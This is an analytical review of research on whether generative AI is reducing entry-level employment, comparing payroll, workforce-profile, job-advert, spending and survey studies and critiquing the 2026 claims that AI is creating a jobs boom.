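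The team argues that a recovery from the pandemic should have stopped once the gap returned to normal, so something else must explain the last 17 points. This is a fair point, but the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It averaged about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 until the release and about 0.4 points a month from then to June 2026. A second cause may have taken over and continued the decline at about the same pace, or a single cause may have driven it since 2020.

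Other researchers have also found early declines. Morgan Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT's release. A Census Bureau working paper by Tucker found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell just after the release. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, in Tucker's adjusted data, some of that trend may have begun earlier.

### Education, remote work and the hiring slowdown

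Adjusting for education weakens the Stanford result more than adjusting for any other factor the team tested. In the firms the team followed from 2018, adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the top and bottom fifths from 17.9 points to 9.1. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces the gap to 8.0 points, and it is no longer statistically significant.

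AI exposure and education overlap. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates, so comparing the most and least exposed fifths partly compares graduate with non-graduate work. If the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, or if employers had too many of them, employment in exposed occupations would suffer even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that education may be part of how AI affects jobs. In their account, AI is best at replacing knowledge that people can write down and teach in a classroom, and young graduates have more of this codified knowledge than experience. If so, adjusting for education would remove some of the effect they want to measure. They treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

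The results are mixed when occupations are grouped by their share of workers with degrees. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, young people in the more AI-exposed jobs still fell behind, which education cannot easily explain. Where more than 70% have degrees, early-career employment declined overall, with only small differences by AI exposure. That weak pattern is a problem for the AI explanation, because we might most expect AI to matter in graduate office work.

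Remote work is another possible cause, because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that AI exposure explained much less of the fall in junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. When the Stanford team repeated that analysis with ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted the fall and remote work did not. Lambert and Schindler had used Revelio's data and defined junior workers by its seniority grades, while the Stanford team defined them by age. At least in this case, changing the data source and the definition of a junior worker was enough to reverse the conclusion.

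A general slowdown in hiring could also affect exposed occupations more, even without any effect from AI. A warehouse worker aged 23 may have started at 18, but a junior accountant usually starts after university. If every firm stopped hiring for two years, a warehouse would still have some workers aged 22 to 25 whom it had hired as teenagers, while an accounting firm would have far fewer workers of that age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the same gap appears in occupations that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where people start work at more similar ages.

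### The gap in national surveys

The ADP gap is also much larger than the one in the best national survey, the Census Bureau's large annual American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, early-career employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data and by 2.2 points in the survey. The survey estimate has a 95% interval from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point gain.

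The gap in professional, information and financial services was similar in both sources, at 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. The sources differ most on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs were 7.4 points behind in the ADP data but 24.5 points ahead in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents may explain some of the difference between the sources. Without the weights, the overall gap in the survey grows to 4.7 points, still much smaller than ADP's.

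Two independent sources show the decline among young office workers, so it is probably real. But the 13% and 19% figures don't necessarily hold for the whole country. Young people who would once have joined ADP's mostly larger clients may also have found work at smaller firms, which the payroll sample largely misses.

Using newer survey data, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates as a group in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The finding held when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This does not directly contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a restaurant counts as employed. It suggests that any loss of jobs exposed to AI has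 mostly affected which jobs young graduates hold rather than whether they have one.

### Problems with exposure scores

All of these comparisons depend on ranking occupations correctly by exposure to AI. The main scores rely on GPT-4's ratings and date from before most firms had tried AI at work. The team repeated its analysis with five other measures, including one that uses conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. With each one, early-career employment fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026, while it grew in the least exposed ones.

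The measures agree less about earlier years. By the main scores, the most exposed occupations were already growing more slowly from around 2020. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that this pattern did not appear when they ranked occupations by their share of Claude conversations. How strong the objection about timing looks therefore depends on the score used.

Scores based on chatbot logs reflect what people do with AI, but the logs do not record users' occupations, so a model has to estimate which job's tasks a conversation resembles. A student's programming homework can therefore raise the score for software developers. The March 2025 Claude data, which the team uses for its main results, also cover only the consumer app and leave out companies that build Claude into their own software.

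Another difficulty is that a low augmentation score may mean only that hardly anyone uses Claude for an occupation's work. In the two groups with the lowest scores, the average occupation accounts for just 0.01% and 0.09% of conversations. The team got similar results after leaving out occupations with little use. When it repeated the analysis with Claude data from September 2025 to April 2026, automation was still linked to falling early-career employment, at 8.4% per standard deviation, but the pattern for augmentation became less consistent.

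Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, argues that the scores are better than critics think. The main ones closely match how people used Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, which is good evidence. Chandar adds that the scores predict changes in employment, which random scores would not, and that this is some evidence that they measure something real. This second argument is weaker, because a score that only picked out graduate office jobs would also predict falling employment if those jobs were declining for another reason.

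### The missing record of AI use

ADP removes the names of its clients before researchers see the data, so the Stanford team can't look up which of them use AI.

As a partial substitute, Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their residents use Claude relative to the size of the workforce. Early-career employment in the most exposed fifth fell about 19% in the states with the highest use, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. That pattern is what we would expect if AI were responsible, but heavy-use states probably also have more technology companies, and a slump in that industry could produce the same result.

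In October 2025, eight months before the Ramp–Revelio study appeared, Chandar suggested a better source for measuring adoption, writing that "business spend data seems promising." Chandar discussed Ramp's AI Index in particular and had some reservations about its coverage.

Chandar would prefer evidence from an experiment in which an AI company offers discounts to randomly chosen firms and then tracks their employment for months or years. Because the selection is random, firms with and without the discount should otherwise grow alike, so a lasting difference in hiring would be hard to attribute to interest rates, education or funding.

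## Other studies of firms: job postings, freelance spending and surveys

Without such an experiment, researchers have looked for other signs that a firm uses AI, including the jobs it advertises, the freelancers it stops paying and what its workers report in surveys. The most direct challenge to the Ramp–Revelio finding comes from two Harvard economists who used the same workforce data and got the opposite result.

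### Firms that advertise for AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that entry-level employment fell at US firms that adopted generative AI. They used Revelio's job histories for 281,111 firms. They define junior workers as those in Revelio's lowest two seniority grades, the same group Kharazian and colleagues call entry-level.

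They could not see which firms pay for AI, so they looked for firms that were recruiting people to install it. They searched 199 million job adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "prompt engineering", and 603,152 contained at least one. They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 adverts for "GenAI integrators", people who would build generative AI into the firm's work or run it there. A firm counts as an adopter if it posted at least one such advert between September 2021 and March 2025. These 10,433 integrator firms make up 3.7% of the sample but account for 16% of its jobs.

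The adverts seem to identify firms where people use AI. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of job descriptions mentioning generative AI on workers' own profiles rose by about 3.5 percentage points at integrator firms and 0.7 points elsewhere.

From 2015 to 2022, entry-level employment followed much the same path at integrator firms as at other firms. It then dropped at integrator firms, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at integrator firms for years, and that trend showed no break.

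The 9% figure comes from the May 2026 revision. In the first version, from August 2025, Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated the fall at 7.7% and found the largest cuts in entry-level hiring in wholesale and retail trade. They now describe the cuts as spread across industries. They also downloaded the job histories again for the revision to include people who had updated their profiles late, so slow updating is unlikely to explain the result.

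A second calculation, which economists call a triple difference, compares entry-level with senior staff inside each firm. For example, if entry-level employment falls 6% at integrator firms while senior employment grows 5%, the gap is −11 points. If entry-level employment grows 1% at other firms and senior employment grows 3%, the gap there is −2 points. The difference between the two gaps is −9 points, which is also roughly what Hosseini and Lichtinger found. Like the firm-by-month control in the Stanford study, this method removes firm-wide growth, including the kind Kharazian and colleagues set out to measure.

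Total headcount at integrator firms may have fallen behind by much less than 9%. Entry-level workers are about 41% of their staff, so a 9% fall in entry-level jobs reduces the total by just under 4%. The number of senior staff would need to grow about 6% more than at other firms to make up for it. The two studies' findings therefore clearly conflict on entry-level jobs, but not necessarily on total headcount.

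### Fewer hires rather than more departures

Because job histories record when people join and leave, Hosseini and Lichtinger could separate hiring from departures, which the Ramp–Revelio study did not do. From 2023, integrator firms hired about four fewer entry-level workers a quarter than they would have if their hiring had changed as it did at other firms. Entry-level departures also fell, by about one a quarter. Promotions out of the entry-level grades rose, but far too little to matter.

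The paper puts the fall in hiring at about 80% because it compares a drop of four hires a quarter with an average of 5.06. That average appears to cover all the firms in the sample, most of which are much smaller than the integrator firms. The paper's descriptive figures imply that integrator firms hire about 15 entry-level workers a quarter, so a drop of four is closer to 25%. The smaller figure also fits the headline result better, since a net loss of about three workers a quarter for six quarters is 18 people, or 8% of the roughly 225 entry-level workers at an average integrator firm.

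Job adverts give some evidence about which work is disappearing. In a sample of 1,000 firms, the tasks most exposed to AI became rarer in integrator firms' adverts for entry-level jobs after ChatGPT's release, compared with other firms' adverts. This result is only marginally statistically significant. Adverts for senior jobs showed no such change. Hosseini and Lichtinger also checked whether entry-level workers were taking on tasks once done by senior staff, and found no such shift.

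They interpret these results with a model in which AI changes the demand for entry-level workers in three ways:

change in entry-level labour = −(labour on tasks that AI takes over) + (change in labour on tasks they keep) + (labour on tasks they take from senior staff).

The model holds the firm's output fixed, so it leaves out the extra work that lower costs might bring in. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that this extra work could offset some of the fall.

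### Whether AI caused the fall at integrator firms

Timing is a problem for the main comparison, which treats a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised for an integrator in 2025. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first such advert, for a total of roughly 500 by the end of 2022. Entry-level employment began to fall in early 2023, when about 95% of the firms that would eventually advertise for an integrator had not yet done so.

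Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were acting on what they expected AI to do. If a manager expects AI to do a trainee's work in two years, it is cheaper not to hire the trainee now than to lay someone off later. As evidence, they cite a tripling of mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. They add that if firms overestimated what AI could soon do, the fall may be temporary.

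They also ran an event study that measures time from each firm's first integrator advert, using the same Callaway–Sant'Anna method as the Ramp–Revelio study. Relative to other firms, entry-level employment is flat for the two years before the advert, begins to fall about two quarters afterwards, and is 8% lower after two years. This is stronger evidence than the main comparison, because a general shock in 2023 would not coincide with each firm's own advert date. But it does not fit well with the idea that firms cut hiring in anticipation, since their entry-level employment should then have started to fall behind before they advertised. Both results could hold if the firms that advertised in 2023 account for most of the early drop.

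Higher interest rates and the correction in technology are the obvious alternative explanations, as they are for the Stanford result. Hosseini and Lichtinger adjust for changes in each broad industry that affect entry-level and senior staff differently, and the fall remains. They also found that integrator firms did not shrink more than others when interest rates rose unexpectedly between 2015 and 2021. This is some evidence against the interest-rate explanation, though rates rose much further and faster in 2022 and 2023 than at any time in those years.

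A hiring correction is harder to rule out in the results by occupation. Between 2018 and late 2022, the difference in entry-level employment growth between highly exposed occupations and the least exposed ones was about 14 log points higher at integrator firms than at other firms. About seven of those points had disappeared by early 2025. AI could have caused the reversal, but so could a decision to stop adding programmers and analysts after several years of unusually fast hiring. Senior employment in the same occupations kept rising, which is harder to explain by a general correction, unless firms corrected mainly by hiring fewer beginners.

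### Why the same data gave the opposite sign

Kharazian and colleagues do not cite the Harvard study, although both teams used Revelio's data and its seniority grades. The table shows the main differences in design.

| | Harvard, May 2026 version | Ramp–Revelio, heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of adoption | One advert for an AI integrator | Three months of payments to AI vendors |
| Share of firms in the sample | 3.7% | 8% |
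| Average headcount | 546 | 27 |
| Comparison firms | Firms that posted no such advert | Future heavy adopters |
| End of data | March 2025 | February 2026 |
| Entry-level employment | About 9% lower after six quarters | 12% higher on average over two years |

The Harvard and Ramp–Revelio studies count different firms as adopters because they use different signs of adoption. An insurer with 600 employees that advertises for an engineer to automate its claims letters is an adopter in the Harvard study, even if it pays for AI through an existing software contract that Ramp would not recognise. A 20-person start-up that buys coding agents for everyone is a heavy adopter in the Ramp–Revelio study, but the Harvard study counts it as a non-adopter if its founders set the tools up themselves.

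The insurer may be just as committed to AI. An integrator paid $150,000 a year would cost a firm of 546 people about $23 per employee per month, not far below the $34 that heavy adopters pay vendors, but Ramp's records don't count wages as AI spending. An established firm that recruits someone to change how its departments work may also want to do the same work with fewer people, while a start-up may want to build its product faster.

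The Harvard study's non-adopters must also include many firms that use AI, because far more than 3.7% of US firms do. Hosseini and Lichtinger argue that misclassifying these firms would shrink their estimate towards zero. That is right if AI has a similar effect at every firm. But if small firms that buy AI hire more beginners, as the Ramp–Revelio estimates suggest, their growth raises the baseline for integrator firms and makes the fall at those firms look larger.

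Firm size is plausibly part of the explanation. Light adopters in the Ramp–Revelio study average 193 employees, which makes them closer in size to integrator firms than heavy adopters are. The entry-level share of their staff fell slightly, the same direction as the Harvard result but a much smaller change. However, small adopters shrank in the Danish central bank's study, which suggests that size is less decisive.

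The choice of later adopters or never-adopters as the comparison group seems to explain little of the difference from the Harvard result. When Kharazian and colleagues switched to never-adopters, which is closer to the Harvard approach, their entry-level estimate barely changed for heavy adopters. For light adopters it rose, moving further from the Harvard result.

The best way to find out would be to check the same firms for both signs of adoption. Revelio has job adverts as well as job histories, so the Ramp–Revelio team could check which firms in its sample have advertised for integrators, and whether entry-level employment fell at those firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger could also report their estimate separately for firms with fewer than 50 employees.

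Earlier studies of firms do not settle which result is more typical. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite Babina and colleagues, who found that US firms investing in AI during the 2010s grew faster in sales and employment. Hampole and colleagues found that exposure to AI lowered demand for the affected work between 2010 and 2023, but that more productive firms expanded elsewhere, so total headcount changed little. Both studies mainly cover the years before firms could buy tools like ChatGPT.

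### Large firms in the United States and Europe

*Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, also uses Revelio's data but, like the Stanford study, compares more and less exposed occupations within each firm. It covers 3,907 large firms in the United States and 2,150 in the European Union. It uses the same firm-by-month control as the Stanford study but groups workers by Revelio's seniority grades instead of by age.

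The table shows changes between October 2022 and October 2025. The last two columns give employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, after removing changes that affected the whole firm.

| | Total change, US | Total change, EU | Relative change in most exposed fifth, US | Relative change in most exposed fifth, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | −8.6% | −8.1% | −3.1% | −3.2% |
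| Second-lowest grade | −7.2% | −6.4% | −5.3% | −4.0% |

Employment in the third grade, by contrast, grew by 10% in the United States and 17% in Europe. Large firms were employing fewer beginners and more people one step above them. Promotions could explain some of this, since they move workers from one group to the next.

The within-firm gaps are statistically significant but small compared with the overall decline. Employment in the lowest grade fell by more than 8%, but it fell only about 3% further in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Much of the decline in entry-level jobs at these firms must therefore have been in occupations where AI can do little.

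The way Bagnoli and colleagues chose their exposure score probably makes the gaps look more orderly than they are. They tried three scores on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones share index. With the Eloundou scores, which the Stanford team also uses, second-grade employment fell 5.4% in the least exposed fifth and 9.2% in the most exposed. With a score based on the tone of news coverage about AI and each task, the falls were 1.9% and 12.4%, and employment fell further at each step up in exposure. Partly because of that pattern, the team chose the news-based score for the main analysis, which uses a larger sample. Finding the same pattern there is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially if the larger sample includes some of the same companies.

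They also used 800 randomly chosen firms to calculate the correlation between each occupation's exposure score and the change in its share of employment. In the United States, the correlations for the two lowest grades were about −0.09 and −0.08 with larger occupations weighted more heavily, so exposure accounts for less than 1% of the variation between occupations. In Europe, the correlations were −0.22 and −0.18, so exposure accounts for less than 5%.

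The study has no information on which firms use AI, and it covers only firms with at least 300 positions in the region. But in Revelio's seniority data, beginners also fall behind in exposed occupations when researchers compare jobs inside large firms. The gap between the Stanford and Ramp–Revelio results therefore does not come simply from using payroll records instead of online profiles, or age instead of seniority.

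Evidence from other European countries is mixed. Lodefalk and co-authors (2026) studied Swedish employers using job adverts and official employment records. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations has fallen about 5.5% since ChatGPT's release, relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, while employment of workers over 50 has risen slightly. Bagnoli and colleagues cite a British study that found junior employment fell because firms reduced hiring, and a Finnish study of whole-population records that found almost no difference between more and less exposed occupations in the first two years.

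### Replacing freelancers with AI

Firms can replace freelancers with AI without reducing their headcount. A few months before the Ramp–Revelio study, Stevens, one of its three authors, looked for this in Ramp's payment records. The companies in the sample had all bought work through online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022.

Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these companies' total spending that went to the marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%. The share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that had used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

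Ramp's *AI's first substitution* explains why freelancers might be the first to lose work. A company can let a freelance contract expire without severance pay or a formal process. Freelancers also tend to sell well-defined tasks, such as writing a blog post or fixing code, which need little knowledge of the company and suit language models.

To test whether the same firms were switching from freelancers to AI, Stevens grouped companies by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. The marketplaces' share then fell by 15 percentage points more in the most reliant group than in the least reliant, while the share going to AI providers rose by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by an extra three cents of AI spending in the most reliant group and 30 cents in the second most reliant group. The changes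 in spending shares imply about five cents in the most reliant group (0.8 ÷ 15), which is closer to the 20- to 25-fold saving that Stevens also reports.

The calculation probably overstates the saving because it leaves out the employees who now run the AI tools and check the tools' output. Stevens notes that the payment data may not include extra engineering staff and computing costs.

It is also unclear how much of the drop is due to AI. A company might spend most of its budget on a freelance website project in spring 2022, then buy other things by 2025, including a few AI subscriptions. The calculation would treat that as AI replacing freelancers. Companies that rely unusually heavily on freelancers in one period tend to rely on them less later, regardless of AI, and the sample excludes companies that started with no freelance spending, which could have offset this decline. The freelance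 share of spending can also fall because a company starts paying more of its other bills through Ramp. Stevens acknowledges that the most reliant companies were spending significantly more on the marketplaces in late 2021, before ChatGPT, which suggests that their share was already falling.

Studies of the marketplaces themselves make substitution more believable. Stevens cites one in which demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills such as chatbot development held steady or grew. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), an OpenAI analysis of Upwork's data from November, found that AI-related job posts had substantially larger budgets than other posts. Clients bought more hours per contract, while the hourly rate differed less. AI therefore also creates freelance work, although larger projects do not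 show that the total amount has grown.

Freelancers matter for the Ramp–Revelio result because they would not normally appear in a client's headcount. A company might have 25 employees and the equivalent of five full-time freelancers. If it replaced all the freelancers with AI and hired two engineers, its headcount would rise 8%, from 25 to 27, while its total workforce, including freelancers, would fall from 30 to 27.

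This probably explains little of the 10% gain at heavy adopters. Even companies that used the marketplaces spent only 0.66% of their total spending there at the start, or $6,600 a year for a company that spends $1 million. Three extra employees at a heavy adopter cost more than 50 times that. Firms may buy more freelance work outside the marketplaces, but neither study measures it. Stevens cautions that the findings do not show that the total number of jobs fell, since demand for people who set up and maintain AI could grow faster than AI replaces other work.

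### What Danish workers reported

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard measured AI use by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 2023 and 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations that are highly exposed to AI, and they linked the answers to official records. They compared workers who had adopted AI chatbots with those who had not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

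Hosseini and Lichtinger report that AI use spread quickly in Denmark, but that Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours there. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. The evidence is unusually good for the people it covers, because it combines direct reports of AI use with records that do not depend on online profiles.

The result is compatible with a fall in hiring. If a Danish accounting firm keeps all its accountants on the same pay and hours but takes on two trainees instead of four, the accountants' records show no change, and a survey of the firm's staff misses the two people it did not hire. Both this result and the Danish central bank's finding that small adopters fell below trend because they recruited less could therefore be true.

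### What managers say, and why firms are not jobs

Managers' predictions can be a poor guide to what employers do. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey by the website Intelligent.com in which 78% of 804 US hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. In their own data, departures of entry-level workers fell at integrator firms relative to other firms, and those firms cut entry-level jobs by hiring fewer people.

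Even an accurate survey of what firms have done can mislead if readers treat a share of firms as a share of jobs. Suppose a survey reaches 11 firms that use AI. Ten have 20 employees each, and each has added two people because of AI. The eleventh has 5,000 employees and has cut 50. Ten of the 11 firms report growth, but the 11 together have lost 30 jobs.

Weighting each answer by the firm's headcount helps, but it gives only the share of workers at firms that grew or shrank. To estimate the change in jobs, a survey has to ask how many positions each firm added or cut.

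A survey must also ask managers to judge what would have happened without AI. A manager whose headcount rose by five this year can only guess whether it would have risen by three or by eight without AI. Managers of growing firms may credit AI for hiring that would have happened anyway, and executives who are cutting jobs for other reasons may find AI a convenient explanation. Firm records, by contrast, show what happened to headcount but not why.

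### The Revelio tracker

In July 2026, shortly after publishing the joint study with Ramp, Revelio Labs launched its AI Labor Market Tracker, a monthly set of indicators on job adverts, employment, pay and the content of jobs. According to Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work* (2026), the first release showed falling demand for workers, particularly junior ones, in some occupations exposed to AI, while headcount grew faster at companies that had adopted AI than at others.

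This one source shows both the Stanford pattern and the Ramp–Revelio pattern. Simon, the Revelio economist who co-wrote the Ramp–Revelio paper, concludes that "adoption and growth and employment can coexist". In 2025, Simon had found evidence of weaker demand for beginners. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that this earlier analysis showed entry-level job adverts down more than 35% since January 2023. The falls were steepest in roles exposed to AI, where adverts for senior jobs increased.

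The summary does not give the size of either trend in the tracker. The tracker compares adopters with non-adopters, but the two groups were already growing at different rates before adoption, so it adds little evidence that AI causes growth.

Its more original finding is that what people do in their jobs is changing faster than it used to. Revelio Labs uses workers' descriptions of their work and employers' job adverts to estimate how work activities are distributed across the economy. In the past, about 4% of activities would have had to change to restore the previous year's distribution. By August 2026 this had risen to 8%, and 94% of the change was happening within occupations. If a marketing assistant stops drafting copy and starts checking copy drafted by AI, the job title and headcount stay the same, so the change would not show up in any of the studies of employment.

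Some of that increase might have arisen because many people now use AI to write their profiles and job adverts, which could alter the wording even if the work is the same. Comparing the descriptions with surveys of how workers spend their time would help show how much of the increase reflects changes in the work itself.

### Where the studies agree and where they clash

The most consistent finding across the studies is that when employers reduce junior employment, they hire fewer people, and departures do not rise. Hosseini and Lichtinger found this at integrator firms, the Danish central bank at small adopters, and the Stanford team in exposed occupations. Raymond and Dillon, whose November 2026 study is the most recent on individual firms, found a similar pattern in technical jobs. The Ramp–Revelio study does not report hiring, so it cannot confirm or contradict this pattern.

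The Ramp–Revelio and Harvard studies disagree about whether firms that adopt AI end up with fewer entry-level workers. The Ramp–Revelio estimates show more entry-level workers at small firms that spend heavily on AI, while the Harvard estimates show fewer at firms that advertise for AI integrators. The conflict is real because both studies follow firms that adopt AI. Differences in firm size and in how each study identifies adoption probably explain some of it, but nobody has yet shown how much.

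The evidence is also less independent than the number of studies suggests, because the Ramp–Revelio, Harvard and MIT teams, Raymond and Dillon, and the tracker all take their employment figures from Revelio. If young people became slower to create online profiles, or less likely to list their first job, several of these studies could show a fall in entry-level employment that had not happened. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared Revelio's data with official statistics and found that the mix of industries, occupations and ages stayed stable between 2021 and 2025, which makes such a general change less likely. The Stanford payroll records and the Danish and Swedish registers do not depend on profiles, so they are a better check on whether hiring of young workers has slowed.

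## The September 2026 "jobs boom" argument and the national figures

Studies of individual firms have found different effects of AI on junior jobs, but much of the public debate in 2026 was about the whole economy. Lobbyists and commentators used the Ramp–Revelio result to argue that AI creates jobs nationally, which the study did not measure. The Economist quantified that claim in September.

### How the Ramp–Revelio result travelled

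David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, and two lobbying and research groups used the study to argue against predictions of mass job loss. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, contrasted it with a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs* treats the study as some of the best evidence so far that AI complements workers, and calls for a national plan to speed up AI adoption through tax policy, research funding and training.

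Light adopters made up 70% of the adopters in the sample and showed no detectable gain. Even if AI caused all of the growth at heavy adopters, persuading ordinary firms to buy a few subscriptions might add no jobs. A firm can also grow by taking customers from a rival that then shrinks, which leaves national employment unchanged. ITIF argues that the whole economy benefits because automation lowers prices. If legal work gets cheaper, for example, clients have more to spend on restaurants and home repairs. This argument may well be right, but it rests on economic theory, and the study provides no evidence for it.

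NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, used the result to argue against proposed state laws, including some that would require employers to give notice of layoffs caused by AI. NetChoice's *The Companies Betting Biggest on AI Are Hiring the Most* contrasts the Stanford team's exposure scores, which it calls a forecast, with invoices that record what firms bought. It acknowledges that adopters were already growing faster. But it wrongly claims that light adopters looked no different from firms that never adopted AI. Light adopters gained 6.5% relative to those firms and showed no gain only when compared with future light adopters. It also wrongly reports that young workers became a larger share of staff, although the study grouped workers by seniority, not age.

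The study is also weak evidence against a law on layoff notices, because headcount does not show how many people a firm laid off.

Paul Roetzer of SmarterX, one of the critics, questioned the scale of the gains as well as how many people growing firms would once have hired. In his hypothetical example, a company with 50,000 employees cuts a fifth of them over three years, eliminating 10,000 jobs. That is more than twice the roughly 4,500 extra jobs that the Ramp–Revelio estimates imply for all 1,664 heavy adopters. SmarterX also cites a Bloomberg report that technology and finance are losing about 28,000 jobs a month. Official figures for the information and financial sectors show similar combined losses in August and September 2026, but a gain of 6,000 in October. Roetzer is right that cuts at a few large employers can outweigh hiring at many start-ups, but his example is not evidence that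 this has happened.

### The Economist's million jobs

The Economist counted jobs by industry and occupation instead of following firms, so its argument did not depend on the Ramp–Revelio study. It estimates that AI has contributed around one million new American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023. The table shows the main estimates it draws on.

| Source of the estimate | Jobs | What it counts |
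|---|---|---|
| The Economist, five industries that build and equip data centres | 320,000 | Growth since 2023 beyond the trend in construction and manufacturing |
| The Economist, engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists | 730,000 | Growth since 2022 beyond the trend in professional jobs |
| LinkedIn, data-centre jobs | Nearly 500,000 | Jobs created from 2023 to 2025 |
| LinkedIn, AI-specific jobs | 640,000 | Jobs created from 2023 to 2025 |
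| Gad Levanon, Burning Glass Institute | About 1 million | Professional jobs that would not exist without AI |

The article does not show the calculation behind the total, but the first two figures add up to 1.05 million. The other figures seem to be checks.

Those checks are less independent than they look, because LinkedIn produced two of them and Levanon's database relies mostly on LinkedIn career histories. The Economist's and Levanon's estimates of about a million also do not confirm each other, because they count different jobs. About 30% of The Economist's 1.05 million are in construction and manufacturing, while Levanon counts only professional jobs, either at companies built around AI or in AI roles elsewhere. In addition, a software engineer whose employer changes the title to "AI engineer" can appear in the data as a new AI job.

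The case for a construction boom is strong even without an exact count. The Economist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that annual spending on chips, servers, buildings and power for AI is about $500 billion higher than in 2022. Spending on data-centre construction alone is running at more than $75 billion a year, up nearly 60% from a year earlier. Pay also shows that employers are competing for these workers. The job site Indeed finds that installation and maintenance jobs at data centres advertise wages about 40% above those for comparable work elsewhere, and hourly earnings in electrical-equipment manufacturing rose more than 13% in the year to June.

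### How to calculate jobs above trend

Jobs above trend are the jobs in an industry or occupation beyond the number it would have had if it had grown like a chosen benchmark:

jobs above trend = *E*₁ − *E*₀ × (*B*₁ ÷ *B*₀),

where *E*₀ and *E*₁ are employment in the group at the start and end, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ are employment in the benchmark.

Suppose the data-centre industries employed 2 million people in 2023 and 2.4 million in 2026, while employment in construction and manufacturing as a whole grew 4%. At that rate the data-centre industries would have reached 2.08 million, so they have 320,000 jobs above trend. If employment in construction and manufacturing had grown 8%, the figure would be 240,000.

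The calculation attributes to AI all of these industries' growth above the benchmark, including growth that had other causes. Employment in electrical contracting rises whether contractors are wiring data centres, hospitals or the chip factories that Congress began to subsidise in 2022. The Economist acknowledges that grid upgrades and other factory building played a part, and that AI did not create all of the 730,000 professional jobs, but it subtracts nothing for these other causes from its total of about a million. That total is therefore closer to an upper limit on what these two groups contributed than to a central estimate.

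An industry can also rise above its employment trend by drawing workers from other industries. When a welder leaves a car-parts plant for a transformer factory, employment rises in the data-centre industries and falls in the benchmark, so the gap between them widens even though national employment hasn't changed. The article's own evidence suggests that this happens. Wages are rising fast because workers are scarce, and the head of one transformer factory told a visiting economist that she most needed someone to run a production line. Such an employer can fill many of its jobs only by attracting people who already work elsewhere.

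AI may also have affected the benchmark used to calculate the 730,000 professional jobs. In a hypothetical example, engineers, developers and data scientists grow from 6 million to 6.91 million while professional employment grows 3%, which puts them 730,000 above trend. If professional employment would have grown 5% had AI not reduced the demand for writers and analysts, the same occupations would be only 610,000 above trend. The other 120,000 jobs would have been counted as gains from AI only because AI had held back employment in other professions.

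There is a smaller bias in the opposite direction. The benchmark for professionals includes engineers and developers, so their growth raises it and makes their lead look smaller.

The Economist also suggests that AI creates jobs by making services cheaper. It notes that from 2023 to 2025, employment grew about 11% among paralegals and 6% among market-research analysts, two occupations many people expected AI to replace, compared with about 2.5% nationally. But the article picks these two from hundreds of occupations and gives no evidence that lower prices increased demand for their work.

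### Layoffs and the people firms never hired

The comparison uses different standards of proof for jobs created and jobs destroyed. A job counts as created by AI if it belongs to an industry or occupation that grew unusually fast, whatever the cause, but it counts as destroyed only if an employer laid someone off and the layoff was publicly linked to AI. ITIF makes a similar comparison for 2024, setting 119,900 jobs created against 12,700 layoffs.

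A company can cut jobs without laying anyone off. For example, a call centre with 1,000 agents might normally lose 300 a year. If it installs a chatbot and replaces only half of those who leave, it will have 850 agents after a year, but the 150 lost jobs won't appear in a count of layoffs. In SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, human-resources executives report that AI's effects show up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

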